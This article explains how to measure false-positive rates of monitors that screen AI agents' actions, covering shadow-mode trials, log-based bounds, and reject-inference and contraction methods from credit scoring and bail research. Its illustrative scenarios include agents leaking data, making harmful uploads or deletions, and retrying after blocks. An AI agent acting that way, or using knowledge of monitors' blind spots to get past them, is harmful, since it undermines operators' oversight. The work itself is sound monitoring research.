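*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 hospital admissions. Every stay ends, so each prediction can eventually be checked. But there is no date by which harm from an agent's action must surface, so the company can only say that none has surfaced so far.

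Checking for an early sign of harm can shorten the wait. *AI as an intervention*, an article on clinical AI, suggests that a silent trial can measure an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. For example, if an agent puts an access token on a web page, the company can check whether outsiders can read the page without waiting for a stranger to use the token.

When harm surfaces late, a flag that looked like a false positive turns out to be correct, so the estimated rate falls. If 20 of the 800 flagged actions that seemed harmless in the hypothetical deployment proved harmful after the deadline, the rate would fall from 0.80% to 0.78%. The company can calculate the rate after one, two and three months to see whether it is still falling.

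### How to label the flagged actions

Reviewers need to check each flagged action and what followed from it rather than wait for incident reports, because people may notice a loss without tracing it to the agent. Medical researchers often omit this kind of check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies. Most report technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer report checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients.

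A reviewer who knows that the monitor flagged an action may search harder for harm or defer to the monitor. Pal and colleagues guard against this by giving a stronger model the policy and the interaction, but not the monitor's verdict. They treat a disagreement between the two models as an error only after independent adjudicators have ruled on it. The adjudicators also check a sample of the agreements, since both models can make the same mistake.

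The invented company could mix its 1,000 flagged actions with 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones, hide the monitor's verdicts, and show reviewers what each action did. If it investigated only the flagged actions, it would overlook harm among the unflagged ones and overestimate recall. But the monitor misses only 50 harmful actions among the 99,000 it doesn't flag, so the unflagged sample would contain about half of one on average. Its main use would be to keep reviewers from knowing which actions were flagged. Reviewers will make some mistakes, but the company can correct for them if it measures the reviewers' error rate.

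The labelling rules must cover actions that are partly harmful. Some messages in Uber's benchmark combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one. For the same set of verdicts, the guardrail's false-positive rate is 3.6% if these messages are labelled as ones to block and 17.1% if they are labelled as ones to allow. The same problem arises with a chain of shell commands when only one of them does damage. The invented company's specification treats the chain as a single action, so the whole chain counts as harmful.

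### Why flags and disagreements are not errors

Until reviewers have labelled the flagged actions, shadow mode gives only a flag rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a monitor that screens conversations with Claude, rather than an agent's actions, for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The monitor ran in shadow mode on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A first check that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

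The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. But even if every flag was a mistake, the monitor would have wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of harmless queries.

Comparing flag rates can also mislead, because differences in traffic or in the details of a system can change the rate considerably. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, which suggests a drop of seven-eighths. But they also list a production rate of 0.073% for their own version of the earlier design, and 0.05% is only about a third lower than that.

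A company that already has a safeguard may review only the cases where the new monitor disagrees with it. Zhang and Jiang (2026) did this in *Owner-Harm*, running a monitor called Nous in shadow mode beside a rule-based system for at least 11 days. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that Zhang and Jiang counted as harmful actions the rules had missed, and 4 that they counted as mistakes.

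Dividing 4 by 30,204 gives about 0.01%, but this would be an unreliable estimate of the false-positive rate. The developer of Nous reviewed only a sample of the 157 detections and knew the monitor's verdicts, a weakness that Zhang and Jiang acknowledge. Most of the detections and all 4 mistakes involved an agent that read data and then sent it somewhere. The detections differed from the mistakes in whether the recipient was legitimate, which is also what Nous had to judge. If a tenth of the 157 were harmless, there would be about 20 false positives and the rate would be five times as high. If all 161 flagged calls were harmless, the rate would be 0.5%.

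The count of 4 also excludes calls that both systems flagged. The existing rules blocked those calls, so no outcomes exist to show whether both systems were wrong.

### What 26 days without a flag can show

Wu built an automated observer that reads the agent system's daily text output and looks for errors the system has turned into plausible prose. The observer judges finished text rather than actions, but its trial shows what shadow mode catches quickly and that a period without alerts proves little.

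On the observer's first production run, a rule against repetitive filler fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources share, and it would have fired again every day. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the observer then ran in shadow mode for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, without flagging anything.

Wu had set three conditions for leaving shadow mode before reading these results. Any recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the observer had to have either a confirmed catch or a period without flags, and it had to cost almost nothing on quiet days. The observer met all three, so Wu switched it to a mode in which its flags could lower quality scores and alert a person.

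A simple calculation shows what the 26 days rule out. Suppose the observer has the same chance p of raising a false alarm each day, independently of other days. The chance of 26 quiet days in a row is then (1 − p)²⁶. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 10.9%

Given the trial result, a false-alarm rate above about one day in nine is unlikely. The operator can quickly approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 11.5%.

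Twenty-six days without a false alarm rule out a fault that causes one every day, like the star-rating fault, but not a rarer fault. An observer that raised a false alarm on 5% of days would still have a 26% chance of raising none in 26 days.

The quiet period also doesn't measure the observer's recall. In an offline test, the observer caught all six known failures that Wu had designed it to catch, but none of four new kinds. It raised no flags in its first 12 recorded days outside shadow mode either. With no flags, the share of flags that are wrong is zero divided by zero, so Wu reports the observer's live precision as undefined rather than 100%.

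A monitor may also raise few flags because it isn't working. A wrong file path once led Wu's observer to scan three disabled jobs for five days while its daily runs reported success. The operator can check for such faults by regularly sending the monitor test actions that it should flag, but must keep these tests out of the results. Wu's test suite added made-up failures to the observer's production records about three times a day for roughly two months.

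For a monitor that checks actions, the upper limit on its false-positive rate depends on the number of harmless actions checked, which grows quickly. If the monitor flagged none of 3,000 independent harmless actions, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.1%. If the 3,000 actions instead came from one job that repeats the same few commands, they would be much weaker evidence about the false-positive rate on other work.

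### What shadow mode cannot reproduce

A new monitor often runs in shadow mode behind a safeguard that is already blocking actions, so it checks only the actions that safeguard allows. In the earlier example of a revised monitor, this cut the apparent false-positive rate to a ninth of the true one. The company could place the new monitor in front of the old one and collect its verdicts on the actions the old one blocks, but those actions still wouldn't run, so their outcomes would remain unknown. Shadow mode therefore works best before any monitor starts blocking.

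Agents also behave differently when nothing stops them. After a real block, an agent may rephrase the command, try another approach or ask the user. The monitor may block these new attempts too. Shadow mode records none of them, so it can't show how much time the agent would lose or whether repeated blocks would halt its work.

Shadow mode can also count too many false positives. Suppose an agent creates a folder on a company server that isn't on the trusted list, then uploads ten files to it. In shadow mode, the monitor might flag all 11 harmless actions. A blocking monitor would stop the agent from creating the folder, so the agent would have nowhere to upload the files. Comparing the full count with a count of only the first flag in each task shows how much such sequences affect the total.

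Medical writers describe a similar limit. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent deployment can test a model's accuracy on incoming cases but can't directly establish that the model reduces pathologists' workload. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that interventions triggered by a model's predictions can change what evaluators later observe.

Pal and colleagues follow shadow mode with a limited rollout to see how the system behaves when it blocks, before a new policy takes full effect. This stage can reveal faults in the blocking mechanism. On the first day that Wu's observer ran outside shadow mode, its verdicts affected the quality scores according to its reports, but the software added the verdicts too late to change the scores.

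The monitor or its traffic may also change after the measurement. Anthropic measured its 0.4% rate with a monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a different model could produce a different rate. Users may give agents longer or riskier tasks once they no longer have to approve each step. The company can measure again, but by then its monitor is blocking actions, so the new data won't include the outcomes of those it blocks.

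### The invented deployment in shadow mode

Suppose the invented company runs its monitor in shadow mode for a month before it enables blocking. The monitor checks 100,000 actions and flags 1,000, all of which still run. After three months, the company has found that 800 of the flagged actions were harmless and 200 were harmful. It has also found 50 harmful actions among the 99,000 that the monitor didn't flag.

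These counts give a false-positive rate of 0.80%, which matches the true rate. The company can also calculate recall and the share of flags that were wrong.

If the labels are correct, the 0.80% rate is exact for that month but less certain as an estimate for similar months. If the monitor always flags 1,000 actions and only the share of them that are harmless varies by chance, the 95% interval is about 0.78% to 0.83%. If the number of flags also varies, the interval widens to about 0.75% to 0.86%. Both intervals assume the actions are independent and the traffic stays the same.

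To get this estimate, the company let 200 harmful actions run that blocking would have stopped. The other 50 would have run anyway because the monitor missed them. A shorter trial would let fewer harmful actions run but give a less precise estimate. In three days, about a tenth of the month, the monitor would check 10,000 actions and flag about 80 harmless ones and 20 harmful ones. The wider kind of interval would then run from about 0.63% to 0.98%, which is about three times as wide as for the full month.

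Scoring an old log causes no further harm, because the actions have already run. But the company needs a log from a time when no monitor was blocking actions, and the agents and tasks of that period may differ from today's.

Limiting agents' permissions can reduce the harm they do in shadow mode. The company can give agents test accounts, credentials that can't change production systems, and network access only to approved sites. It can also make actions easier to reverse by taking snapshots before deletions or holding outgoing messages for an hour. Anthropic similarly says it lets agents edit project files without a check by the monitor because users can review those edits through version control.

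These precautions can distort the estimate. If a snapshot lets the company restore a deleted database in ten minutes, the deletion falls below the company's one-hour threshold for harm, and a correct flag looks like a false positive. Reviewers should therefore judge what the action would have done without the snapshot. Restricting agents to test systems could instead lead the trial to greatly underestimate the false-positive rate in production. In AmPermBench, auto mode blocked authorised actions far more often in high-impact settings than in low-impact ones.

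The company can keep blocking actions that could cause irreversible harm, such as leaking customer data, and run the monitor in shadow mode for everything else. If 100 of the 1,000 flagged actions fall into this group and 60 of those are harmful, the company lets 140 harmful actions run instead of 200. It sees 760 false positives among the 900 flagged actions that run, but doesn't know how many of the 100 blocked actions were harmless. The false-positive rate for the month is therefore between 0.76% (if none were harmless) and 0.86% (if all were).

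## What the logs of a blocking monitor can show on their own

Once a monitor starts blocking, its log no longer contains the outcomes of the actions it flags, but the log still sets limits on the false-positive rate. An operator can narrow those limits by assuming that blocked actions resemble allowed ones in some stated way, but the log cannot confirm that assumption.

### Limits that need no model

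Let B be the number of blocked actions, A the number of allowed actions that were harmless, and x the unknown number of blocked actions that were harmless. The false-positive rate is

x / (x + A)

This fraction rises with x, so the smallest and largest possible values of x give the smallest and largest possible rates. Without further information, x can be anything from 0 to B. In the invented deployment, B is 1,000 and A is 98,950.

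| Measure | If every block was right (x = 0) | If every block was wrong (x = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0% | 1.0% |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 0% | 100% |
| Recall | 95% | 0% |

The company can therefore be sure that its monitor blocks no more than about 1% of harmless actions. That may be all a manager worried about lost work needs to know, but the log doesn't show whether any of the blocks were justified.

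The upper limit on the false-positive rate is almost the same as the block rate because nearly all checked actions are harmless. Cursor's reported block rate is around 4%, so its monitor's false-positive rate is at most about 4%. The block rate is a weighted average of the false-positive rate and recall, so it exceeds the false-positive rate whenever the monitor blocks a larger share of harmful actions than of harmless ones.

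Collecting more of the same data doesn't narrow the range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example of two prediction models that no amount of such data can rank. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. Outcomes are visible for a quarter of the cases, split evenly between 0 and 1, so each model is wrong on half of the visible cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of all cases and the second on 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is 1, the two error rates are reversed.

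It can also be hard to tell from the logs which of two monitors has the higher false-positive rate. If a replacement monitor blocks 0.3% of actions, its false-positive rate is between 0% and about 0.3%, while the old monitor's is between 0% and 1.0%. These ranges overlap, so the replacement could still have the higher rate.

Pal and colleagues warn that neither block rates nor disagreements between a trial policy and the active one should be treated as error rates. They use both only to find cases worth investigating. Two monitors can agree because they make the same mistakes. The revised monitor described earlier agrees with the old one on 99.9% of actions, but both wrongly block the same 800.

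### Evidence that raises the lower limit

The company can rule out low values of x if it knows from another source that harmful actions are rare. Suppose it is confident that at most 500 of the 100,000 checked actions were harmful. It has found 50 of them among the allowed actions, so at most 450 of the 1,000 blocked actions were harmful and at least 550 blocks were wrong. The false-positive rate is then at least 550 / 99,500, or 0.55%, and at least 55% of the blocks were wrong.

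If a monitor blocked B actions, at most H of the actions it checked were harmful, and it is known to have allowed b of those harmful actions, then at least B − (H − b) of its blocks were wrong, so a smaller H gives a higher minimum.

| Most harmful actions possible among 100,000 | Fewest wrong blocks | Range for the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 0% to 1.0% |
| 500 | 550 | 0.55% to 1.0% |
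| 300 | 750 | 0.75% to 1.0% |

The cap can come from an earlier month in shadow mode. The invented company found 250 harmful actions in that month, so a cap of 300 would leave some room for chance. But if the agents have since taken on riskier work, the cap would be too low and the company would overstate how many blocks were wrong. The company can't get the cap from the blocking monitor's log, which contains only the harm that the monitor failed to stop.

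Where users can retry blocked actions, the retries also give a lower limit on the false-positive rate. If users retried 60 blocked actions and none did harm, at least 60 blocks were wrong. In a deployment of this size, that raises the lower limit only to 0.06%.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders face the same problem when they refuse an applicant, because they never learn whether that person would have repaid. Credit analysts try to estimate these missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. A refused applicant who would have repaid corresponds to a false positive.

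To see how these methods would work on a monitor's log, suppose the invented company's actions fall into three kinds. The company cannot see the last column.

| Kind of action | Allowed | Harmful among allowed | Blocked | Harmful among blocked (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 98,000 | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| Uploads to unlisted sites | 1,000 | 40 | 500 | 50 |
| Deletions in production | 0 | 0 | 300 | 150 |
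| **Total** | **99,000** | **50** | **1,000** | **200** |

*Outcome imputation*, which credit analysts call extrapolation, applies the pattern among allowed cases to the blocked ones. Of the allowed uploads, 4% were harmful, so the company would expect 20 of the 500 blocked uploads to be harmful and 480 to be harmless. It would expect almost none of the 200 routine commands to be harmful. With more detailed records, the company could fit a statistical model to the allowed cases and use it to predict harm among the blocked ones from many features at once.

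Some versions turn each prediction into a definite label. A hard cutoff labels a case bad only if its predicted risk exceeds a threshold. With a 50% threshold, the company would label all 500 blocked uploads harmless, because each has a predicted risk of only 4%. Parceling avoids this by assigning labels at random within each risk group, in proportion to the group's expected rate of bad cases. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that an analyst can raise the expected rate for refused applicants, but the method then works only if the analyst chooses the right increase.

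*Reweighting* uses the allowed cases to stand in for similar blocked ones. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) describes the usual procedure. The analyst sorts applicants into bands by their estimated chance of acceptance, then multiplies each accepted case by the number of applicants in its band divided by the number accepted. The company checked 1,500 uploads and allowed 1,000, so each allowed upload gets a weight of 1.5. The 960 harmless ones then count as 1,440, and the additional 480 are the estimate of how many blocked uploads were harmless.

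Both calculations give 480 because both assume that blocked and allowed actions of the same kind are equally likely to be harmful. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", which means that among actions with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. The condition is false in the invented deployment, where 10% of the blocked uploads were harmful, compared with 4% of the allowed ones, because the monitor read each command and picked out some of the more dangerous uploads.

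The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this error. If 40 of 1,000 allowed uploads are harmful, applying the 95% interval for that rate to the 500 blocked uploads gives about 15 to 27 harmful ones. The true number is 50. More data would narrow the interval around 20, leaving it even further from 50.

Imputation will tend to overestimate the false-positive rate of any monitor that can to some degree tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The actions such a monitor blocks will be more dangerous than allowed actions of the same kind, so imputation will count too many of them as wrong blocks.

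### Why a fixed threshold leaves nothing to compare

The monitor allowed none of the 300 deletions, so the company has no harm rate to apply to them, and the reweighting formula would divide by zero. This is a failure of overlap, meaning that one kind of case had no chance of being allowed.

A statistical model would still produce an estimate for the deletions by extending patterns it found in routine commands and uploads. If it predicted that 10% of the deletions were harmful, a figure the company could not check, the company would count 270 more wrong blocks. Adding these to the 200 routine commands and 480 uploads would give 950 wrong blocks and an estimated false-positive rate of 0.95%, compared with a true rate of 0.80%.

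*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that overlap rarely holds when people decide cases by predicting the outcome, because the cases that seem clearest to them never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to them. Kozodoi and colleagues produced a similar gap by simulating a lender that accepted applicants below a risk threshold. No accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on one feature, although the most common values in the whole population lay in that range.

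Recording more information makes the missing-at-random condition more plausible but overlap less plausible, so it doesn't solve the problem. If the company stores everything that the monitor read, the monitor can't have relied on anything outside the record. But a monitor that blocks every action above a fixed score will always give the same verdict on the same input, so no blocked action has an allowed counterpart with that input. Grouping actions into broad kinds restores some overlap but hides differences within each group that affected the monitor's decisions. A language-model monitor may give different verdicts on the same input, which creates some overlap near the threshold but none for actions that it always blocks.

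The estimate is also unreliable when overlap fails almost completely. Suppose the monitor had allowed just one production deletion. Reweighting would make that one action represent all 300 blocked ones. The estimated false-positive rate would be about 0.68% if that deletion did harm and about 0.98% if it didn't.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats both conditions as necessary for a single estimate and gives only ranges when the decision-maker may have seen information that isn't in the record.

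Some methods try to correct for unrecorded information. The Heckman model estimates the decision and the outcome together and allows unrecorded factors to affect both, but its standard form assumes normally distributed errors. Another approach uses a shadow variable, which predicts the outcome but does not affect the decision once the outcome and the other recorded features are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger data set, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Bücker explains that lenders use any characteristic that helps predict default, so that characteristic affects the decision. Agent monitors pose the same difficulty, because a good monitor should use any feature of a command that predicts harm.

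The company could restore overlap by allowing a random sample of the actions that the monitor would block.

### Tests on applicants whom lenders would have refused

To test reject inference, researchers need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. Few lenders collect this information, because it means lending to people they expect to default.

Crook and Banasik had data on about 12,000 people who applied for a credit product in 1997. The lender accepted almost everyone but recorded whom it would normally have refused. A model built from the applicants it would have accepted classified 76.2% of similar applicants correctly, but only 70.8% of all applicants. Reweighting raised the second figure only to 71.3% and slightly reduced the model's AUC, from 0.782 to 0.777. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad payer as riskier than a randomly chosen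 good one.

The researchers also simulated lenders of varying strictness. When the lender accepted only the safest fifth of applicants, testing the model on accepted applicants overstated its accuracy by 19 percentage points. When it accepted four-fifths, the overstatement was about 3 points. Reweighting made the model worse under the strict thresholds. Extrapolation left its accuracy almost unchanged at every threshold, and Crook and Banasik call it "both useless and harmless". Banasik's *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* reports that reweighting also reduced predictive performance in later experiments on the same sample.

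Their counts also show how wrong a simple imputation can be. In the safest fifth of applicants, 89% were good payers, compared with 45% in the riskiest fifth. If a lender accepted only the safest fifth and assumed everyone else would pay equally well, it would expect about 6,900 good payers among the 7,734 people it refused, but the actual number was 4,714.

Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. The researchers used several methods to predict how well a credit model would perform on the random sample, then compared the predictions with its actual performance.

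| Method | Typical error in the predicted AUC | Typical error in the predicted share of bad loans among those the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | Not applicable | 0.117 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Reweighting was about as inaccurate as ignoring the refused applicants. The doubly robust method combines reweighting with predicted outcomes, and in theory only one of the two models needs to be right. Here, however, its error was more than three times the error from ignoring refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of features and partly to changes they had to make so the method would work with credit data.

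Bayesian evaluation, their own proposal, did much better. It randomly labels each refused applicant as a defaulter or not, using the default probability from an existing credit model, then repeats the process and averages the results. The method depends on those probabilities being roughly right. For an agent monitor, the obvious source of probabilities is the monitor's own risk scores, but their accuracy is part of what the company wants to test. If the monitor gave its 1,000 blocked actions an average 90% chance of being harmful, the company would estimate 100 wrong blocks and a false-positive rate of 0.10%, one-eighth of the true rate.

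Kozodoi and colleagues also tested whether reject inference produced better credit models. Training only on accepted applicants gave an AUC of 0.798, reweighting gave 0.804, and their own method, which labels only selected refused applicants, gave 0.817. Labelling every refused applicant as bad, which is like assuming that every block was right, reduced the AUC to 0.668.

Data on accepted cases can also be a poor basis for choosing between models. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) ranked a set of credit models by their AUC on accepted applicants and again on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so a model's rank on accepted applicants was almost unrelated to its rank on the unbiased sample.

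These studies measure how well a model ranks or classifies applicants, so their error figures don't convert into errors in a monitor's false-positive rate. But they give an operator good reason to distrust a single estimate from imputation or reweighting.

### Reporting a range under stated assumptions

Sensitivity analysis sets a limit on how much blocked and allowed actions differ in danger, instead of assuming they are equally dangerous. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) sets out a general version. For cases with the same recorded features, it defines δ as the probability of the outcome among unselected cases minus its probability among selected ones. For a monitor, this is the harm rate among blocked actions minus the rate among similar allowed ones. The analyst chooses lower and upper limits for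 δ, then calculates every error rate that fits the data and those limits.

If both limits on δ are zero, the method assumes that outcomes are missing at random. If δ can take any possible value, the result is the range that needs no model. Between these extremes, the analyst can set the limits as multiples of the harm rate among allowed cases. For example, if that rate is p for one kind of action, the analyst might assume that the rate among blocked actions of the same kind is between p and 3p.

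The invented company can apply this to its log in four steps.

1. It calculates the harm rate among allowed actions of each kind.
2. It assumes that blocked actions of the same kind are at least as dangerous, since the monitor should do better than chance, and chooses a maximum multiple.
3. It calculates the fewest and most harmless actions that could be among the blocks of each kind. For deletions, which have no allowed counterparts, it uses the full range of 0 to 300.
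4. It adds up the results and puts the lowest and highest totals into x / (x + A).

| Highest harm rate for blocked actions, relative to allowed ones of the same kind | Harmful uploads among the 500 blocked | Wrong blocks in total | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 680 to 980 | 0.68% to 0.98% |
| Twice as high | 20 to 40 | 660 to 980 | 0.66% to 0.98% |
| Three times as high | 20 to 60 | 640 to 980 | 0.64% to 0.98% |
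| Five times as high | 20 to 100 | 600 to 980 | 0.60% to 0.98% |

All four ranges include the true rate of 0.80%, but the first does so only because the number of harmless deletions is unrestricted. If the company learned from another source that 150 of the deletions were harmless, assuming equal harm rates for the other actions would give a single estimate of 0.83%, which is too high. Allowing up to three times the harm rate would give a range of 0.79% to 0.83%, which includes the true rate.

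The deletions therefore account for most of the uncertainty, contributing 300 of the 340 actions between the lowest and highest totals in the third row. The company would gain most by investigating them first. Mansouri tested prioritizing cases this way on loans with known repayments, by hiding some outcomes and then revealing a selection. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much uncertainty each would remove, cut the uncertainty about a model's largest errors by a median of 61%. Revealing the same share at random cut it by 16%.

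The results also depend heavily on how the company groups its actions. Blocked uploads were 2.5 times as likely to be harmful as allowed ones, so a maximum multiple of three is high enough for uploads. But 20% of all blocked actions were harmful, compared with 0.05% of all allowed actions, a ratio of about 400. If the company applied a maximum multiple of three to the whole log, without separating kinds of action, it would conclude that at least 998 of the 1,000 blocks were wrong.

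When harm is common, multiplying its rate can give a probability above 100%, as tripling 50% does. Mansouri instead limits the ratio of the odds, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If half of the visible cases are harmful and the odds for hidden cases may differ by a factor of up to two in either direction, the hidden harm rate lies between one-third and two-thirds. For the uploads, where harm is rarer, tripling the odds raises the rate from 4% to 11.1%, close to the 12% from tripling the rate itself.

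The log can't show which limit is right, but an operator can support its choice with knowledge of the setting or with a proxy outcome that is visible whether or not the action ran. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant's record on other credit products. For a blocked upload, a proxy might be whether a security service later lists the destination as malicious. To use such a proxy in their method, the operator has to assume that it matches the real outcome as often for blocked actions as for similar allowed ones. The operator can also derive limits by comparing decision-makers that handle similar cases but differ in strictness.

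An operator can report how much the assumption can be loosened before a conclusion fails, instead of defending one limit. Rambachan and colleagues did this with 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. If unfunded applicants were as likely to default as similar funded ones, a credit score's AUC would be 0.637. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC would be between 0.575 and 0.705. The score's predictions also had larger errors for applicants with below-median incomes, and this conclusion held until the assumption allowed unfunded applicants to be about 1.69 times as likely to default.

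The invented company could similarly report that at least 60% of its blocks were wrong unless blocked actions were more than five times as likely to be harmful as allowed actions of the same kind. A reader who finds a fivefold difference plausible would then know to doubt the 60% figure.

### Borrowing labels from consistent decisions

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to fill in missing outcomes where overlap fails. If experts almost always make the same decision about a kind of case, the analyst treats the prediction behind that decision as the true outcome. For other cases, the analyst uses the observed outcomes and can reweight them as before.

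They tested this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only for those referrals do the data show whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. The researchers trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the model gave a referral less than a 5% chance of investigation, they added it to the training data as a case that wouldn't have led to a placement.

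On the real data, the method made no difference to the overall accuracy the researchers could measure, probably because there were few referrals that workers consistently rejected. It helped in a partly simulated version, where a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the cases that workers confidently screened out. But the researchers built that version to make the workers' confident decisions correct, so it shows how much the method can help when experts are right and doesn't test whether they are.

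The invented company's monitor blocked every production deletion, so the same rule would label all 300 as harmful. The company would then count 680 wrong blocks and estimate a false-positive rate of 0.68%, missing the 150 harmless deletions. It would also use the monitor's decisions as evidence that those decisions were right.

Labels from engineers who refused such deletions before the company had a monitor would be less circular, but the engineers could share a mistake. For instance, they might all refuse to delete folders with "prod" in the name, even though half of those folders hold only temporary copies. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledge that experts may agree because they share false beliefs or biases, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. Their later method checks whether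 an apparent consensus comes from many experts or only one or two. A single monitor would fail that check however consistent its verdicts were, and several monitors built on the same language model could pass it while all making the same mistake.

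## Comparing a strict monitor with a more lenient one

If two monitors handle similar work and one blocks less, the lenient monitor lets some actions run that the strict one would have stopped. The outcomes of those actions show how often the strict monitor would have been wrong to block them. A company with only one monitor can make the same comparison by using a more lenient threshold in some of its agents' sessions.

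The idea comes from research on bail judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced contraction, which uses the most lenient judge's cases to evaluate a predictive model that would release fewer people.

### How contraction works

An analyst can use contraction, a five-step method, to estimate how many defendants would fail to return to court if a model released, for example, 70% of them.

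1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take all of that judge's cases.
2. Set aside the defendants whom the judge jailed, on the assumption that the model would have jailed them too.
3. Rank the released defendants by the model's risk score.
4. Remove the riskiest ones until those left make up 70% of all the judge's cases.
5. Count the failures among those left and divide by the number of all the judge's cases.

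If the judge decided N cases and released R defendants, and the target release rate is r, the number to remove in step 4 is

R − rN

For example, a judge hears 100 cases, releases 90 defendants and jails 10. At a target release rate of 70%, the analyst removes the 20 released defendants with the highest risk scores, which leaves 70. If 9 of these failed to return, the estimated failure rate is 9 / 100, or 9%. The denominator includes jailed defendants, so a model can lower its failure rate by jailing more people. Comparisons therefore make sense only at the same release rate.

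Contraction doesn't estimate what the ten jailed defendants would have done, so it avoids the error that imputation introduces when a judge relies on information that isn't in the file.

### What contraction assumes

The most lenient judge's cases must resemble the other judges' cases, which is plausible if judges take cases by rota. If that judge handles mostly minor charges, few of the released defendants will fail to return, and the model will look better than it would across the whole court.

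The judge must also be at least as lenient as the model. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, we can't use that judge's cases to estimate what would happen if a model released 95%, because the judge jailed some of the people the model would release.

Contraction assumes that the model would also jail everyone the judge jailed. Suppose the model would jail only 6 of those 10 defendants and release the other 4. To reach a release rate of 70%, it would have to jail 24 of the 90 defendants the judge released, but contraction removes only 20. Contraction therefore counts the outcomes of the four next-riskiest defendants the judge released in place of the four unseen outcomes. The estimate can be wrong by at most 4 failures in 100 cases, and in general by no more than the share of cases in which the model would release someone the judge jailed.

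Finally, the judge needs enough cases. With 100 cases and a true failure rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

### How accurate it was in tests

Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Later simulations measured contraction's error directly, since their designers knew how every refused case would have turned out. In *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labeled Data*, Mathioudakis compares contraction with a method that fills in missing outcomes using a causal model. The basic test used ten simulated data sets of 5,000 cases each. The cases in each set were divided at random among 50 decision-makers, who accepted between 10% and 90% of their cases.

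In this setting, both methods came close to the true failure rates. Evaluation on accepted cases alone did poorly, as did a simple imputation that predicted the missing outcomes from recorded features. Contraction's estimates varied more across data sets. It used the cases of only one decision-maker, and each decision-maker had only 100.

A test with real defendants shows the effect of sample size more clearly. The researchers took 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, whose records included a commercial risk score called COMPAS and whether they reoffended within two years. They divided them at random among simulated judges, who each released the 10%, 50% or 90% of their defendants with the lowest scores. Contraction's error was notably larger with 48 judges, who had about 129 cases each, than with 12 judges, who had about 514 each.

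Contraction also did worse when a factor missing from the data had five times the weight of the recorded one. A likely reason is that a model without this factor often disagrees with judges who can see it, so the agreement assumption fails more often. When no decision-maker accepted more than half of the cases, contraction gave no estimates for acceptance rates above 50%. The causal model did, though its accuracy fell at the highest acceptance rates, where there were no data to check it.

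A company that runs its own monitors can avoid much of this trouble, because it decides how many cases the lenient monitor gets and can record everything the monitor read.

### How researchers compared an algorithm with bail judges

Contraction can also compare a model with a stricter judge. Suppose a second judge at the same court releases 70 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom fail to return. The analyst removes 20 defendants from the lenient judge's 90, as before, and finds 9 failures among the remaining 70. The model's choices lead to 3 fewer failures than the stricter judge's at the same release rate. If the court assigned cases at random, the stricter judge didn't systematically get more difficult defendants, but with 100 cases each, the difference could still be chance.

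Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency between bail judges in this way. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) write in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that this work and that of Lakkaraju and colleagues showed algorithms can reduce reoffending better than some judges. Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi (2022) extended the approach to immigration detention, where variation in which facility a person was sent to, and in that facility's release rate, made it possible to compare strict and lenient practices.

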